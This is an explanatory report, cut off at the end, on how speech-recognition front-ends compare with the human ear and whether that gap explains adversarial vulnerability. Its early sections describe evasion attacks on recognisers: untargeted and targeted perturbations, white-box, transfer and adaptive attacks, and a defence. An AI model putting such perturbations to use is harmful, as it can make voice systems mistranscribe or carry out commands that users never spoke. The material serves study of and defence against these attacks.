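# Speech recognition front-ends, human hearing and vulnerability to perturbations

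## What do an ear and a speech recogniser each do with sound?

In automatic speech recognition, a computer converts speech into text. Most recognisers have two parts. A front-end uses a formula that engineers chose in advance to turn the sound wave into features, a compact table of numbers. A neural network, trained on many hours of transcribed speech, then turns the features into words. The usual front-end computes a log Mel spectrogram, a picture of sound energy over time and frequency whose bands and scale roughly imitate human hearing.

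Good recognisers make few mistakes on clear speech, but they have a weakness that human listeners do not seem to share. An attacker can compute a faint noise, called an adversarial perturbation, that ruins the transcript when added to a recording, even though a person notices little or nothing. In *TransferBreaker*, Nafez, Mahdavi and colleagues (2026) tested this on versions of four large recognisers in Polish, Portuguese and Arabic. The perturbations carried at most about one five-hundredth of the power of the speech, yet they raised the average error rate from 16.4 to 92.6 per cent.

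The front-end is a plausible source of a speech recogniser's vulnerability to perturbations. If it passes on detail that the ear discards, an attacker can put a perturbation into that detail and nobody will hear it. Whether this explanation is right depends on what the ear and the recogniser each do with sound.

### Sound as a signal

Sound is a rapid variation in air pressure. An eardrum or a microphone registers only the pressure at one point as it rises and falls. The number of cycles per second is the frequency, measured in hertz (Hz), and listeners hear a higher frequency as a higher pitch.

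Speech mixes many frequencies at once. In the word "yes", the vocal folds open and close perhaps 100 to 250 times a second during the vowel, so the vowel contains that frequency and its multiples. The final "s" is a hiss with most of its energy several thousand hertz higher. A spectrum shows how much energy a stretch of sound has at each frequency. It is based on Fourier analysis, which treats any wave as a sum of sine waves, each with a strength and a phase (where in its cycle it starts). A spectrum usually shows the strengths but not the phases.

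Sounds vary so widely in power that engineers measure their levels on a logarithmic scale, in decibels (dB). The difference in level between two sounds with powers P1 and P2 is 10 × log10(P1/P2) dB, so a difference of 10 dB means ten times the power, 20 dB a hundred times, and 3 dB about double. The level of a single sound, such as 60 dB for a conversation, is measured relative to a standard pressure close to that of the faintest sound a healthy young ear can detect. The conversation has a million times the power of a sound at that pressure.

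### One word through the ear

NIDCD's *How Do We Hear?* (2015), an outline from the US government's institute for hearing research, describes hearing in six steps. Sound waves travel down the ear canal and make the eardrum vibrate. Three small bones amplify the vibration and pass it to the cochlea, a snail-shaped structure full of fluid, where it sets off a travelling wave along an elastic partition called the basilar membrane. Hair cells on this membrane move with the wave. Those near the wide end of the cochlea respond to high sounds and those near its centre to low ones, so the hiss of the "s" in "yes" and the hum of the vowel activate hair cells in different places.

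The cochlea sorts sound by frequency before any nerve signal exists. It has several thousand hair cells, according to BrainFacts' *Brain Primer*, and each responds most strongly to a narrow range of frequencies. When the fine projections on top of a hair cell bend, channels open and let in charged particles, which creates an electrical signal. The auditory nerve, which has 30,000 fibres according to BrainFacts, carries these signals as electrical spikes to the brainstem. They then pass through the thalamus to the auditory cortex.

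The cochlea filters sound, compresses its range of levels and lets louder components mask some quieter ones before the auditory nerve carries the signal to the brain. The brain identifies a word such as "yes" only later, using that signal and its knowledge of the language, the speaker and the preceding question.

### The same word through a recogniser

A microphone turns the pressure into a voltage, and a converter measures that voltage at regular intervals. Recognisers commonly use 16,000 measurements, or samples, per second. Capturing a wave takes at least two samples per cycle, so this rate captures frequencies only up to 8,000 Hz. A half-second "yes" becomes a list of 8,000 numbers.

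Next, the front-end converts the sound into numerical features. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2022) introduced Whisper, a widely used recogniser, in *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision*. Its front-end takes a 25-millisecond window of sound (400 samples), computes the energy in 80 frequency bands, puts the energies on a logarithmic scale, then moves forward 10 milliseconds and repeats. Half a second of speech becomes about 50 columns of 80 values. This conversion loses information, and Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2021) point out in *A Modularized Approach to Study the Security of Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* that many different sound waves can yield the same features, or nearly the same.

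This is still current practice. The industrial recogniser in *FireRedASR2S* (2026), trained on roughly 200,000 hours of audio, uses the same 80 bands, 25-millisecond windows and 10-millisecond step. The speech encoder of Google's Gemma 4 also starts from log Mel features of 16,000 Hz audio, according to *How Far Can the Gemma 4 Speech Encoder Go* (2026). Some systems instead learn their first stage from the raw samples.

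The front-end's output goes to a trained network, which usually has two parts, an encoder and a decoder. The encoder converts the columns into a shorter sequence of vectors, each describing a moment of sound in the context of the sound around it. Whisper's encoder halves the number of time steps at the outset, so "yes" is reduced to about 25 steps. The decoder then produces text one piece at a time, basing each piece on the encoder's output and the text so far. Using the text so far gives the recogniser something like a listener's expectations about which words follow which.

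Training changes the encoder and the decoder but not the log Mel formula. Abdullah, Warren and colleagues (2020) stress in *SoK*, a survey of attacks on speech systems, that human experts designed this formula and that it stays fixed. A perturbation therefore passes through a hand-designed stage and then a learned one, and either could explain why it succeeds.

### Counting errors and measuring perturbations

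The standard score for a transcript is the word error rate (WER). It compares the recogniser's output with a reference text and counts the fewest word changes that would turn one into the other:

WER = 100 × (substitutions + insertions + deletions) / number of words in the reference

If the reference is "turn the kitchen light off" and the output is "turn a kitchen light", there is one substitution ("a" for "the") and one deletion ("off"), so the WER is 100 × 2/5, or 40 per cent. Insertions can raise the WER above 100 per cent. If the reference is "call home" and the output is "a cold foam", there are three errors for two reference words, and the WER is 150 per cent. In their textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) calculate a WER of 76.9 per cent for a real telephone utterance of 13 words, with six substitutions, three insertions and one deletion.

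WER gives every word equal weight, so losing "not" counts no more than losing "the". It also counts harmless differences of style as errors. Radford and colleagues saw the WER on some datasets fall by up to half when they standardised spelling, contractions and the like before scoring. *Open ASR Leaderboard* (Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) used such standardisation to compare 86 systems on short English recordings. In its figures for March 2026, the best system averaged 5.42 per cent and Whisper Large v3 averaged 7.44. By comparison, a WER above 90 per cent means that hardly any of the transcript is correct.

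For the size of a perturbation, researchers mostly report the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), the level of the original sound relative to what the attacker added:

SNR = 10 × log10(power of the original / power of the perturbation)

If the squared sample values of a recording average 0.01 and those of the perturbation average 0.0001, the ratio is 100, its logarithm is 2, and the SNR is 20 dB. The perturbation has one hundredth of the signal's energy, but its typical swing is one tenth as large, because energy is proportional to the square of the swing. A higher SNR means a quieter perturbation. Nafez and colleagues kept the SNR at 27 dB or more, so their perturbations had at most about one five-hundredth of the signal's energy.

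SNR measures how much an attacker changed the wave, but not whether anyone can hear the change, a limit that Chen and colleagues note in their survey. The same energy might be covered by a loud vowel or plainly audible in the silence between two words, so two perturbations at 20 dB can differ completely in how audible they are.

### Kinds of attack

The US standards agency, NIST (2025), uses the term "evasion" for attacks that alter only the input, not the trained model. The altered input resembles the original but changes the model's output. Adversarial perturbations of speech are evasion attacks.

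An untargeted attack succeeds if the transcript is wrong in any way, so the attacker wants a high WER against the words the speaker said. A targeted attack must produce a text of the attacker's choosing, such as "unlock the front door" from a recording of "call my sister". For targeted attacks, Shah and Raj (2024), in *Revisiting Acoustic Features for Robust ASR*, compute the WER against the attacker's phrase, so a low WER together with a high SNR means success.

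Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. A white-box attack uses full knowledge of the model, including its internal parameters. Few real attackers have that knowledge, but NIST recommends assuming it to test the worst case. In a black-box attack, the attacker sees only the model's outputs, or nothing.

A perturbation computed on one model sometimes works on another, which narrows the gap between white-box and black-box attacks. Researchers disagreed about how often this happens in speech. Abdullah and colleagues found that transfer almost always failed, even between two copies of a recogniser trained in the same way. In response, Chen and colleagues produced perturbations that transferred to commercial systems whose workings they did not know. Nafez and colleagues computed perturbations on public models and applied them, without any queries, to private models fine-tuned from the public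 ones. These perturbations often did nearly as much damage as a white-box attack. Transfer to a fine-tuned model is the easy case, and it leaves open how well perturbations transfer between unrelated recognisers. It is also a common case, since many organisations build their recognisers by fine-tuning public models.

An adaptive attack takes account of the defence it faces. Without adaptive attacks, a defence can look strong merely because nobody has tried to get round it. An early form of the defence that Nafez and colleagues developed held up well against perturbations computed on the public model, but gave limited protection once the attacker trained a stand-in model with the same defence and computed perturbations on that instead, so they had to add a further component. The complete defence cut the average WER under attacks from the public model from 92.6 to 27.8, still well above the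 16.4 that the undefended recognisers score on clean speech.

### Two directions of disagreement

A machine can react to a change that a listener ignores, or treat two sounds as the same when a listener hears them as different. In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) describe neural networks in general as both "too sensitive" to changes that do not matter for the task and "too invariant" to changes that do.

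Adversarial perturbations exploit a recogniser's sensitivity to sounds that human listeners ignore. A listener may be unable to hear a perturbation because the speech drowns it out, or may hear it as a slight hiss and disregard it because it has no bearing on which words were said. A front-end that removed all inaudible sound would remove the drowned-out perturbation but not the hiss.

Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) directly tested for excess invariance in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*. They started from random noise and adjusted it until it produced nearly the same activity in a network as a recorded word did. They call the result a model metamer. When they matched the activity at late stages of two speech networks, the networks still classified the sounds as the original words, but human recognition dropped steeply.

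If the front-end gives two sounds identical features, no later stage can tell them apart, however well trained, so the confusion is due to the front-end alone. If a small change in the sound does alter the features, the network might suppress that change or amplify it until the output is a different sentence, depending on how the network was trained. Showing that the log Mel spectrogram registers an inaudible change therefore doesn't prove that the spectrogram causes the error.

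A speech front-end that blurred away every faint detail could make a recogniser confuse words, because some faint details distinguish one word from another. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) similarly showed, in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, that defending image classifiers against small meaningless changes made them worse at detecting small meaningful ones.

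Shah and Raj ask whether human speech perception has aspects that today's recognisers fail to model, and whether features closer to the ear would help. This raises two questions, which may have different answers: whether the front-end causes the disagreements between listener and machine, and whether a more ear-like front-end would remove them. An ear-like front-end might protect a badly trained network by filtering out inaudible material, even if the training was the real fault. It might also do little good, if the network's errors come from faint sounds that the ear passes on and the brain disregards. Image classifiers give some reason to take the second possibility seriously, because they mostly take raw pixels as input, with no hand-made front-end, and small perturbations fool them too.

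## How closely does the log Mel spectrogram match the cochlea and auditory nerve?

Like the ear, the log Mel spectrogram has wider frequency bands at higher frequencies and compresses a huge range of energies into a small range of numbers, in its case with a logarithm. It omits most other features of hearing. For example, the ear's filters change with sound level, neighbouring frequencies suppress one another, and nerve fibres spike in time with the sound wave.

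### Computing the features

For each 25-millisecond window of 400 samples, the calculation takes five steps:

1. The front-end multiplies the samples by a smooth curve, usually a Hann window, that rises from zero to one and falls back to zero. Without this taper, the abrupt ends of the window would scatter energy across the spectrum.
2. A Fourier transform turns the tapered samples x(n) into 201 complex numbers, X(k) = Σ x(n) e^(−2πikn/400), one for every multiple of 40 Hz from 0 to 8,000 Hz. The size of each number is the strength of that frequency, and its angle is the phase.
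3. Squaring the size gives the energy at each frequency, P(k) = |X(k)|², and discards the phase.
4. A weighted sum groups the 201 energies into 80 bands, E(b) = Σ w(b,k) P(k). The weights for a band form a triangle. They rise from zero at the centre of the band below, peak at the band's own centre and fall to zero at the centre of the band above. The centres lie at equal distances on the Mel scale.
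5. The front-end takes the logarithm of each band's energy, L(b) = log10 E(b).

The window then moves on by 10 milliseconds, or 160 samples.

The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so every implementation needs a floor. Whisper's public code first raises any band energy below 10^−10 to that value. It then raises anything more than 80 dB below the recording's largest value to exactly 80 dB below it. Band energies down to one hundred-millionth of the largest can therefore still affect the features.

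Older recognisers usually added a sixth step, a cosine transform across the 80 values of a column, c(j) = Σ L(b) cos(πj(b + ½)/80), with b running from 0 to 79. The results are Mel-frequency cepstral coefficients, or MFCCs. The first few describe the broad shape of the spectrum, which differs from vowel to vowel, and the later ones finer ripples. All 80 together hold the same information as the column, but engineers commonly kept only the first dozen or so, which smooths the spectrum. Because MFCCs are computed from the log Mel spectrogram, they differ from the ear in all the ways it does.

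### The Mel scale and its critics

The Mel scale came from a listening experiment, not from measurements of the cochlea. In 1937 Stanley Stevens, John Volkmann and Edwin Newman had listeners judge when tones were equally far apart in pitch, and built a scale on which equal steps sound equal. They assigned 1,000 mels to a tone of 1,000 Hz played 40 dB above the listener's threshold. The name comes from "melody". A common formula for converting a frequency f in hertz to mels is:

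m = 2595 × log10(1 + f/700)

The scale is nearly linear well below 700 Hz and nearly logarithmic well above it. The constant 700 is a matter of choice. John Makhoul and Lynn Cosell popularised it in 1976, but Gunnar Fant had used 1,000, and a 1977 textbook used 625. Malcolm Slaney's widely copied software uses a straight line up to 1,000 Hz and a logarithm above it. None of these curves exactly fits the listeners' judgements. For example, a 1940 version of the experiment put 4,000 Hz at about 2,250 mels, while the formula with 700 gives 2,146.

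In 2009, Donald Greenwood, a student of Stevens who had worked on Mel-scale experiments in 1956, raised the more basic objection that the scale appeared to be biased by flaws in the experiments. He argued that anyone who wanted a Mel scale should repeat the work with more listeners, both musicians and non-musicians, and control carefully for the order in which they heard the tones.

Greenwood also mapped the cochlea itself, relating each frequency to the place where it makes the basilar membrane vibrate most. *A comparative study of eight human auditory models of monaural processing* (Osses Vecchi, Varnet and colleagues, 2022) uses a version equivalent to f = 20,682 × 10^(−0.0618x) − 141, where x is the distance in millimetres from the wide end of the cochlea. On this map, frequencies below 1,000 Hz take up half of the stretch that serves 20 to 8,000 Hz. The Mel formula gives those frequencies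 1,000 of its 2,840 mels, or 35 per cent, so only about 28 of the 80 bands lie there. The front-end therefore follows the cochlea's general trend but gives low frequencies a smaller share than the cochlea does.

### Filter widths

The usual measure of an auditory filter's width is its equivalent rectangular bandwidth (ERB). This is the width of a rectangular filter that has the same peak and lets through the same total energy from a noise with equal energy at all frequencies. Brian Glasberg and Brian Moore derived the standard formula in 1990 from experiments in which noise masks a tone. With f in kilohertz, it is:

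ERB = 24.7 × (4.37f + 1)

This gives about 133 Hz at 1 kHz and 457 Hz at 4 kHz.

The Mel formula puts 8,000 Hz at 2,840 mels. Eighty overlapping triangular filters need 82 corner points, separated by 81 equal gaps of 35.1 mels. One mel covers about 1.51 Hz near 1 kHz and 4.17 Hz near 4 kHz, so the gaps there are about 53 Hz and 146 Hz wide. Each triangle is two gaps wide at its base but has the same area as a rectangle of equal height that is one gap wide, so the gap width is the figure to compare with the ERB. By this measure, the Mel filters are only about a third to two-fifths as wide as the ear's.

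The comparison leaves out the effect of the analysis window. Because it is so short, a 25-millisecond Hann window spreads a pure tone over about 60 Hz. This matters most at low frequencies, where the triangular filters are narrowest.

| Frequency | Mel filter alone | Mel filter with window blur | Ear, standard formula | Ear, sharper formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 Hz | 28 Hz | about 65 Hz | 46 Hz | 26 Hz |
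| 1,000 Hz | 53 Hz | about 80 Hz | 133 Hz | 79 Hz |
| 4,000 Hz | 146 Hz | about 165 Hz | 457 Hz | 208 Hz |

The last column comes from a second formula that Osses Vecchi and colleagues use for some of their models. It gives the ratio of a filter's centre frequency to its width as 12.7 × f^0.3, with f again in kilohertz. One basis for such sharper estimates is the faint sounds that a healthy cochlea emits.

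Hearing scientists have long disputed which formula is right for people, because nobody can routinely record from single nerve fibres in a living human ear. Verschooten, Desloovere and Joris (2018), in *High-resolution frequency tuning but not temporal coding in the human cochlea*, came closer than most studies to doing this. They passed a needle electrode through volunteers' eardrums and recorded the summed response of the auditory nerve to tones. The tones followed a masking noise with a gap in its spectrum. In the nine people with usable tuning data, the filters were about 1.6 times as sharp as in cats and chinchillas and 1.3 times as sharp as in macaque monkeys. After a correction based on animal data, the results agreed well with the sharper estimates.

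If the sharper formula is right, the front-end and the ear separate frequencies about equally well at 1 kHz. At 4 kHz the front-end is finer than the ear under either formula, and it can register a shift of energy within a single auditory filter. At 200 Hz it is coarser. The exact figures depend on the software. Slaney's version of the Mel scale makes the triangular filters about 38 Hz wide at 1 kHz and 154 Hz at 4 kHz, before any blur.

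### Filters that respond to the sound

A triangular Mel filter keeps the same shape at every sound level, but the cochlea's tuning depends on how loud the sound is. The cochlea has inner hair cells, which pass signals to the nerve, and outer hair cells, which push back on the vibrating membrane and amplify faint sounds near the frequency to which each place is tuned. As the sound gets louder, this amplification shrinks and the tuning becomes broader.

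*A FPGA Implementation of the CAR-FAC Cochlear Model* reproduces recordings from a chinchilla's cochlea that show this change in shape. The response falls off more steeply on the high-frequency side when the sound is quiet, and its peak moves towards lower frequencies as the sound gets louder. Osses Vecchi and colleagues note that later work disputed the movement of the peak and attributed it to a shallower slope on the high-frequency side. The broadening can be large. In one of the models that Osses Vecchi and colleagues tested, the average filter at 100 dB was about three times as wide as the standard formula predicts.

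The same mechanism compresses the range of sound levels. According to Kondylidis, Vavakou and van der Heijden (2025), in *The spatial buildup of nonlinear compression in the cochlea*, the mammalian ear reduces a range of more than 100 dB to less than 40 dB before the inner hair cells respond. Compression depends on frequency. At a given place on the membrane, the response to a tone well below the preferred frequency grows by 1 dB for every 1 dB increase in sound level, while the response to tones above the preferred frequency can grow by as little as 0.1 dB.

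Kondylidis and colleagues measured vibrations at ten points along a short stretch of the cochlea in anaesthetised gerbils to find out where the compression happens. They played two tones 20 Hz apart, so the combined sound rose and fell through a range of levels 20 times a second. The compression built up gradually as the wave travelled along the membrane, and continued to build up beyond the point of greatest vibration. This supports the idea that many outer hair cells each make a small adjustment. Kondylidis and colleagues give the example of a chain of 100 elements, each varying its gain by 0.5 dB, which can vary the total gain by 50 dB.

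Since all sounds travel along the same membrane, a loud tone that reduces the gain also weakens the response to other tones nearby. This is called two-tone suppression. At high sound levels, low frequencies suppress much higher ones more than the higher ones suppress them. The effect appears both on the membrane and in the auditory nerve, and it probably accounts for much of the masking that listeners experience between different frequencies.

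Single tones represent speech poorly because speech has energy at many frequencies at once. *Basilar Membrane Responses to Tones and Tone Complexes* (Versteegh and van der Heijden, 2012) therefore compared how the gerbil basilar membrane responds to single tones and to wideband sounds. The membrane's tuning, and how it changed with sound level, were very similar for both. The main difference was a constant shift in effective level, which a simple gain control predicted well.

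The log Mel spectrogram has no such suppression between neighbouring frequencies. The energy in one band affects the value in another only through the slight overlap between adjacent triangular filters and the blur of the window. Shah and Raj observe that modern recognisers largely lack this suppression, partly because the cochlear models that simulate it tend to be slow.

### What the logarithm does to faint sounds

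The logarithm is the front-end's only form of compression, and it increases by the same amount each time a band's energy doubles. The base-10 logarithm rises by 0.301 when the energy goes from 1 to 2, and also when the energy of a nearly silent band goes from 0.000001 to 0.000002.

Shah and Raj instead use a cube root in their gammatone features. With it, the loud band rises from 1 to 1.26 and the quiet one from 0.01 to 0.0126, so the quiet band changes by only a hundredth as much.

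Measured cochlear compression falls between the logarithm and the cube root of energy. *Probing hair cell's mechano-transduction using two-tone suppression measurements* summarises the usual finding that the basilar membrane's vibration grows in proportion to the sound at low levels and more slowly at high ones. *Amplification through local critical behavior in the mammalian cochlea* reports the strength of the compression, based on the electrical response of the hair cells in 78 experiments on 48 gerbils. Where compression was strongest, the response grew on average by 0.33 dB for each decibel of sound. This corresponds to the cube root of sound pressure, or the sixth root of energy, since energy is proportional to pressure squared. The cube root of energy therefore compresses loud sounds less than the gerbil cochlea does where its compression is strongest.

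For a rough comparison, suppose the cochlea's response is proportional to sound pressure up to 30 dB and grows by a third of a decibel per decibel above that. (One of the models that Osses Vecchi and colleagues compare also begins to compress at 30 dB.) The table gives the effect of doubling a band's energy, relative to the effect of doubling it at 80 dB.

| Level of the band | Logarithm | Cube root of energy | Simplified cochlea |
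|---|---|---|---|
| 80 dB | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 20 dB | 1 | 0.01 | 0.16 |
| −20 dB (inaudible) | 1 | 0.0005 | 0.0016 |

For audible sounds, the logarithm imitates this curve better than the cube root does. *Adaptation in auditory processing* (Willmore and King, 2022) reports that listeners can detect changes of about 1 dB over much of the range of hearing. The logarithm also suits this ability well, because it gives equal steps per decibel.

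The most serious mismatch is for sounds too faint to hear. As a sound fades, the cochlea's response shrinks towards nothing, but the logarithm keeps falling by the same amount with every halving of energy until it reaches the floor. Whisper's floor only partly fixes this. If the loudest band in a recording is at 60 dB, the floor is at −20 dB, below what people can hear at any frequency. The front-end also cannot identify which bands are inaudible, because a digital recording does not specify how loudly it will be played.

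### From vibration to nerve spikes

Bharadwaj, Verhulst and colleagues (2014) report in *Cochlear neuropathy and the coding of supra-threshold sound* that each human ear has roughly 3,500 inner hair cells. Each cell connects to 10 to 30 nerve fibres, depending on its place in the cochlea, and each fibre connects to only one hair cell. When a cell's voltage rises, it releases a chemical transmitter that makes its fibres fire spikes.

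A single auditory nerve fibre covers only a small part of the range of loudness we can hear. Fibres fall into three groups according to how often they fire in silence. About 60 per cent fire often and respond to the faintest sounds, but their firing rate stops rising 20 to 30 dB above their threshold, around the level of comfortable conversation. The other two groups fire less in silence and respond only to louder sounds, but they keep responding to changes at higher levels. The brain can cover the whole range by combining the groups. By contrast, one value in a log Mel spectrogram covers every level from the floor to the loudest sound in the recording, with the same precision throughout.

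The nerve also emphasises change. Willmore and King describe how the firing rate peaks almost at once when a steady tone begins, drops within a few milliseconds, then settles more slowly to a plateau. When the tone stops, the rate briefly dips below its resting level. The main cause is that the junction between hair cell and fibre uses up transmitter faster than it can replace it. Steady background noise also shifts the range of levels to which a fibre responds, so that the fibre can signal sounds that would have pushed it to its maximum in quiet. The log Mel formula does not adapt to earlier sound. It gives a steady vowel nearly the same column at the beginning as half a second later, so any emphasis on change has to come from the trained network.

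The largest loss of detail is in timing. For a low tone, auditory nerve fibres tend to fire at the same point in the wave's cycle, which is called phase locking. A fibre may skip cycles, so the gaps between its spikes for a 500 Hz tone cluster around multiples of 2 milliseconds. The spikes thus carry the fine structure of the wave as well as its strength. At higher frequencies, the fibres no longer phase-lock to individual cycles, but their firing still follows the envelope, the slower rise and fall in the sound's strength.

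Each 25-millisecond window of a log Mel spectrogram reduces 12 or 13 cycles of that 500 Hz tone to a single energy value. The window also blurs the envelope. When a speaker's vocal folds open 100 times a second, sound at high frequencies comes in pulses 10 milliseconds apart. Nerve fibres can follow these pulses, but the window averages over two or three of them.

The upper frequency limit of phase locking in people is uncertain. Verschooten, Desloovere and Joris estimated it at about 3.3 kHz from their needle recordings, compared with 4.7 kHz in cats and 4.1 kHz in macaques. *The upper frequency limit for the use of phase locking* (Verschooten, Shamma and colleagues, 2019) collected leading researchers' views on whether the brain uses all of this timing. The researchers agreed that the brain compares the timing of waves at the two ears up to about 1.5 kHz. For other uses of phase locking,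 their estimates ranged from 1.5 to 10 kHz.

Brian Moore based his high estimate on how well listeners can tell two tones apart. Measured as a proportion of the frequency, this ability worsens up to about 8,000 Hz and then levels off, as expected if listeners rely on timing up to that point and on place in the cochlea beyond it. Moore also pointed out that the needle recordings had a weak signal and needed several corrections. Andrew Oxenham replied that the decline might arise in the brain rather than the ear, because the brain has little practice with very high tones. Even if the lowest estimate is right, the brain uses timing that the front-end discards.

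Auditory nerve spikes are partly random. In silence, a fibre fires much like a Poisson process, with spikes occurring independently at a steady average rate, except that it cannot fire again for a short time after each spike. *Animal models of spontaneous activity in the healthy and impaired auditory system* cites William Siebert's old argument that this randomness must limit how finely anyone can tell sounds apart, since all auditory information reaches the brain through the nerve.

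Random variation in firing limits a single fibre much more than a large group. Ignoring the dead time, a fibre that averages 100 spikes a second fires about 2.5 times in 25 milliseconds, give or take 1.6. A thousand such fibres fire about 2,500 times, give or take 50, or 2 per cent. Very small changes in a sound can still be too small to detect against that variation. A log Mel front-end adds no noise, so the same recording always produces the same numbers, and even a tiny change in the wave can alter them.

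| Property | Log Mel spectrogram | Cochlea and auditory nerve | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency spacing | 35% of the bands below 1 kHz | About half of the length serving 20 Hz to 8 kHz | Rough |
| Filter width | About 80 Hz at 1 kHz, 165 Hz at 4 kHz | 79–133 Hz at 1 kHz, 208–457 Hz at 4 kHz | Fair at 1 kHz, too narrow at 4 kHz |
| Filter shape | Fixed triangle | Lopsided, and broader for loud sounds | Poor |
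| Compression | Logarithm at all levels above the floor | Proportional for faint sounds, strongly compressed for louder ones | Fair for audible sounds, poor for inaudible ones |
| Suppression between neighbours | None | Loud tones weaken the response to others nearby | Absent |
| Adaptation over time | None | Strong response at onset, then a decline | Absent |
| Phase locking | None | Up to about 3.3 kHz in one human study | Absent |
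| Range of a single channel | The whole range above the floor | 20–30 dB for the most sensitive fibres | Absent |
| Random spiking | None | Spikes vary from one hearing to the next | Absent |

### Computational models of the ear

Hearing scientists have built models that supply many of the missing properties. The simplest in common use is the gammatone filterbank, a set of filters that work side by side. Each filter responds to a click with a short tone that swells quickly and dies away:

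g(t) = a t^(n−1) e^(−2πbt) cos(2πft + φ)

Here f is the filter's centre frequency, b sets its width, n controls how the tone builds up, and a and φ are the tone's strength and phase. The shape dates from a 1972 description of recordings from cats. Engineers usually take the widths and spacing from the ERB formula, so the filterbank matches the ear's frequency resolution at moderate levels. The filterbank still outputs waves, which preserves timing. But the filters are linear. When Osses Vecchi and colleagues tested two models built on them at 40, 70 and 100 dB, the filters did not broaden, and their output grew in proportion to the input.

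The gammatone features in Shah and Raj's experiments are even simpler. They are computed by applying gammatone-shaped weights to an ordinary Fourier spectrum and then taking a cube root. This changes the compression and the shape of the bands, but the phase has already been discarded.

CARFAC (Cascade of Asymmetric Resonators with Fast-Acting Compression) is a model of the cochlea from Richard Lyon and colleagues at Google. Sound passes through a chain of filters, much as a wave travels along the basilar membrane. A simulated outer hair cell at each stage adjusts the damping, and a slower gain control spreads its effect to neighbouring stages. The model therefore reproduces compression and level-dependent tuning, and one channel can reduce the response of another. It also produces distortion tones, the extra frequencies that a real cochlea adds when it receives several tones together.

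Lyon, Schonberger and colleagues (2024), in *The CARFAC v2 Cochlear Model in Matlab, NumPy, and JAX*, changed the inner hair cell stage so that its output follows individual cycles of the sound wave less closely at high frequencies. At 3 kHz, the part of the output that follows the wave is about half as large as in the first version. A store of simulated transmitter runs down and recovers within milliseconds, which produces a strong response at the onset of a sound. The model outputs a smooth measure of activity, without random spikes. One version runs in JAX, a machine-learning framework, so engineers can train CARFAC's settings together with a neural network.

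CARFAC is also used outside speech. *Bio-inspired efficient cyclostationary analysis in machine and underwater acoustic recordings* (2026) applies CARFAC with 64 channels to machine sounds and underwater recordings.

Transmission-line models follow the physics more closely. They divide the basilar membrane into hundreds of short sections and solve equations for how each one moves and how the fluid couples it to the others. Baby and Verhulst (2018), in *Machines hear better when they have ears*, explain that such a model simulates waves in both directions, including those that travel back out and make the ear emit sound. The coupling also produces suppression between tones, so the model needs no separate rule for it. These models are slow because each section depends on the ones before it, which prevents a computer from working on all of them at once. Speech recognisers have therefore kept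 to simpler filters.

The model of Ian Bruce, Yousof Erfani and Muhammad Zilany (2018) is mainly a model of the nerve. It represents the cochlea with filters whose width and gain change with the sound, rather than solving its mechanics. It then simulates the inner hair cells and their junctions with nerve fibres, where each junction has a limited number of sites that can release transmitter. The output is a series of random spikes from fibres of all three groups, with adaptation, phase locking and a maximum firing rate. Because the spikes are random, a user has to run the same sound many times to get a stable average. Osses Vecchi and colleagues used 100 repetitions.

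CoNNear is a neural network designed to be as realistic as a transmission-line model but fast enough for everyday devices. In *A convolutional neural-network model of human cochlear mechanics and filter tuning*, Baby, Van Den Broucke and Verhulst (2020) ran recorded speech through a transmission-line model and trained the eight-layer network to produce the same vibrations at 201 places along the membrane. They then tested it with clicks and pure tones, which were not in the training data. It reproduced the tuning, how the tuning changes with level, and the compression. Its errors stayed below 5 per cent of the peak response for tones up to 4 kHz at levels under 80 dB.

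CoNNear was trained on speech presented at 70 dB, in which louder and higher-frequency sounds were rare, and its errors grew for those sounds. It was also less reliable on music and other sounds than on speech. CoNNear models only the motion of the basilar membrane, but *A convolutional neural-network framework for modelling auditory sensory cells and synapses* describes companion networks that add the hair cells and nerve fibres.

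These models differ in how closely their simulated hair cells follow the individual cycles of a high-frequency tone. Osses Vecchi and colleagues measured how much this cycle-by-cycle response fell as a tone rose from about 1.1 to 4 kHz. It fell by 60 per cent in one model, by 76 per cent in a transmission-line model and by more than 92 per cent in five others, including that of Bruce, Erfani and Zilany. The amount of fine timing that a recogniser receives at 4 kHz from an "ear-like" front-end could therefore depend heavily on which model its designers chose.

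## Does recognising speech need the detail that the spectrogram discards?

People can follow clear speech with far less detail than a log Mel spectrogram contains. The properties of the ear that the spectrogram leaves out matter more in background noise, and more for recognising a voice or locating a sound than for recognising words. Front-ends that imitate the ear have made small recognisers noticeably better in noise, but where researchers compared them with Mel features in larger or more recent systems, the two performed almost equally well.

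### Speech rebuilt from bands of noise

In *Speech Recognition with Primarily Temporal Cues*, Shannon, Zeng and colleagues (1995) removed nearly all the frequency detail from recorded speech. They split each recording into one to four wide frequency bands and measured the envelope of each. They used each envelope to control the strength of random noise in the same band, then added the bands together. The result keeps the slow rise and fall of the speech but has none of the original wave's fine structure and no harmonics, the multiples of the vocal folds' frequency that give a voice its pitch.

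Eight listeners with normal hearing practised for eight to ten hours in total, then identified consonants, vowels and the words of simple sentences. With three bands, divided at 800 and 1,500 Hz, they got about 90 per cent of the words right. Two bands conveyed over 90 per cent of the information about whether a consonant is voiced, like "b", or unvoiced, like "p", and about whether the speaker stops the air or lets it hiss. The difference between "b" and "d", which depends more on the spectrum, became clearer with each added band.

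Shannon and colleagues also varied how quickly the envelopes could change. Listeners did worse on consonants and sentences when the envelopes kept only fluctuations below 16 Hz, but scores were about the same with limits of 50, 160 and 500 Hz. A log Mel spectrogram with 100 columns a second can represent fluctuations up to 50 Hz, although its 25-millisecond window roughly halves the depth of the fastest ones. It also has 80 bands, while these listeners managed with three. It therefore keeps more than enough detail for recognising clear speech in a quiet room.

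Researchers disagreed about why three or four bands suffice. Shannon and colleagues mainly credited the timing of the envelopes. Loizou and Dorman (1996), in *The role of temporal and spectral cues in speech recognition*, argued that a few bands give reasonable frequency resolution. This is plausible, because when a resonance of the vocal tract moves from one band towards the next, the balance of energy between the two bands changes. Either way, the listeners understood speech without phase locking to the original wave.

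### Taking phase locking away

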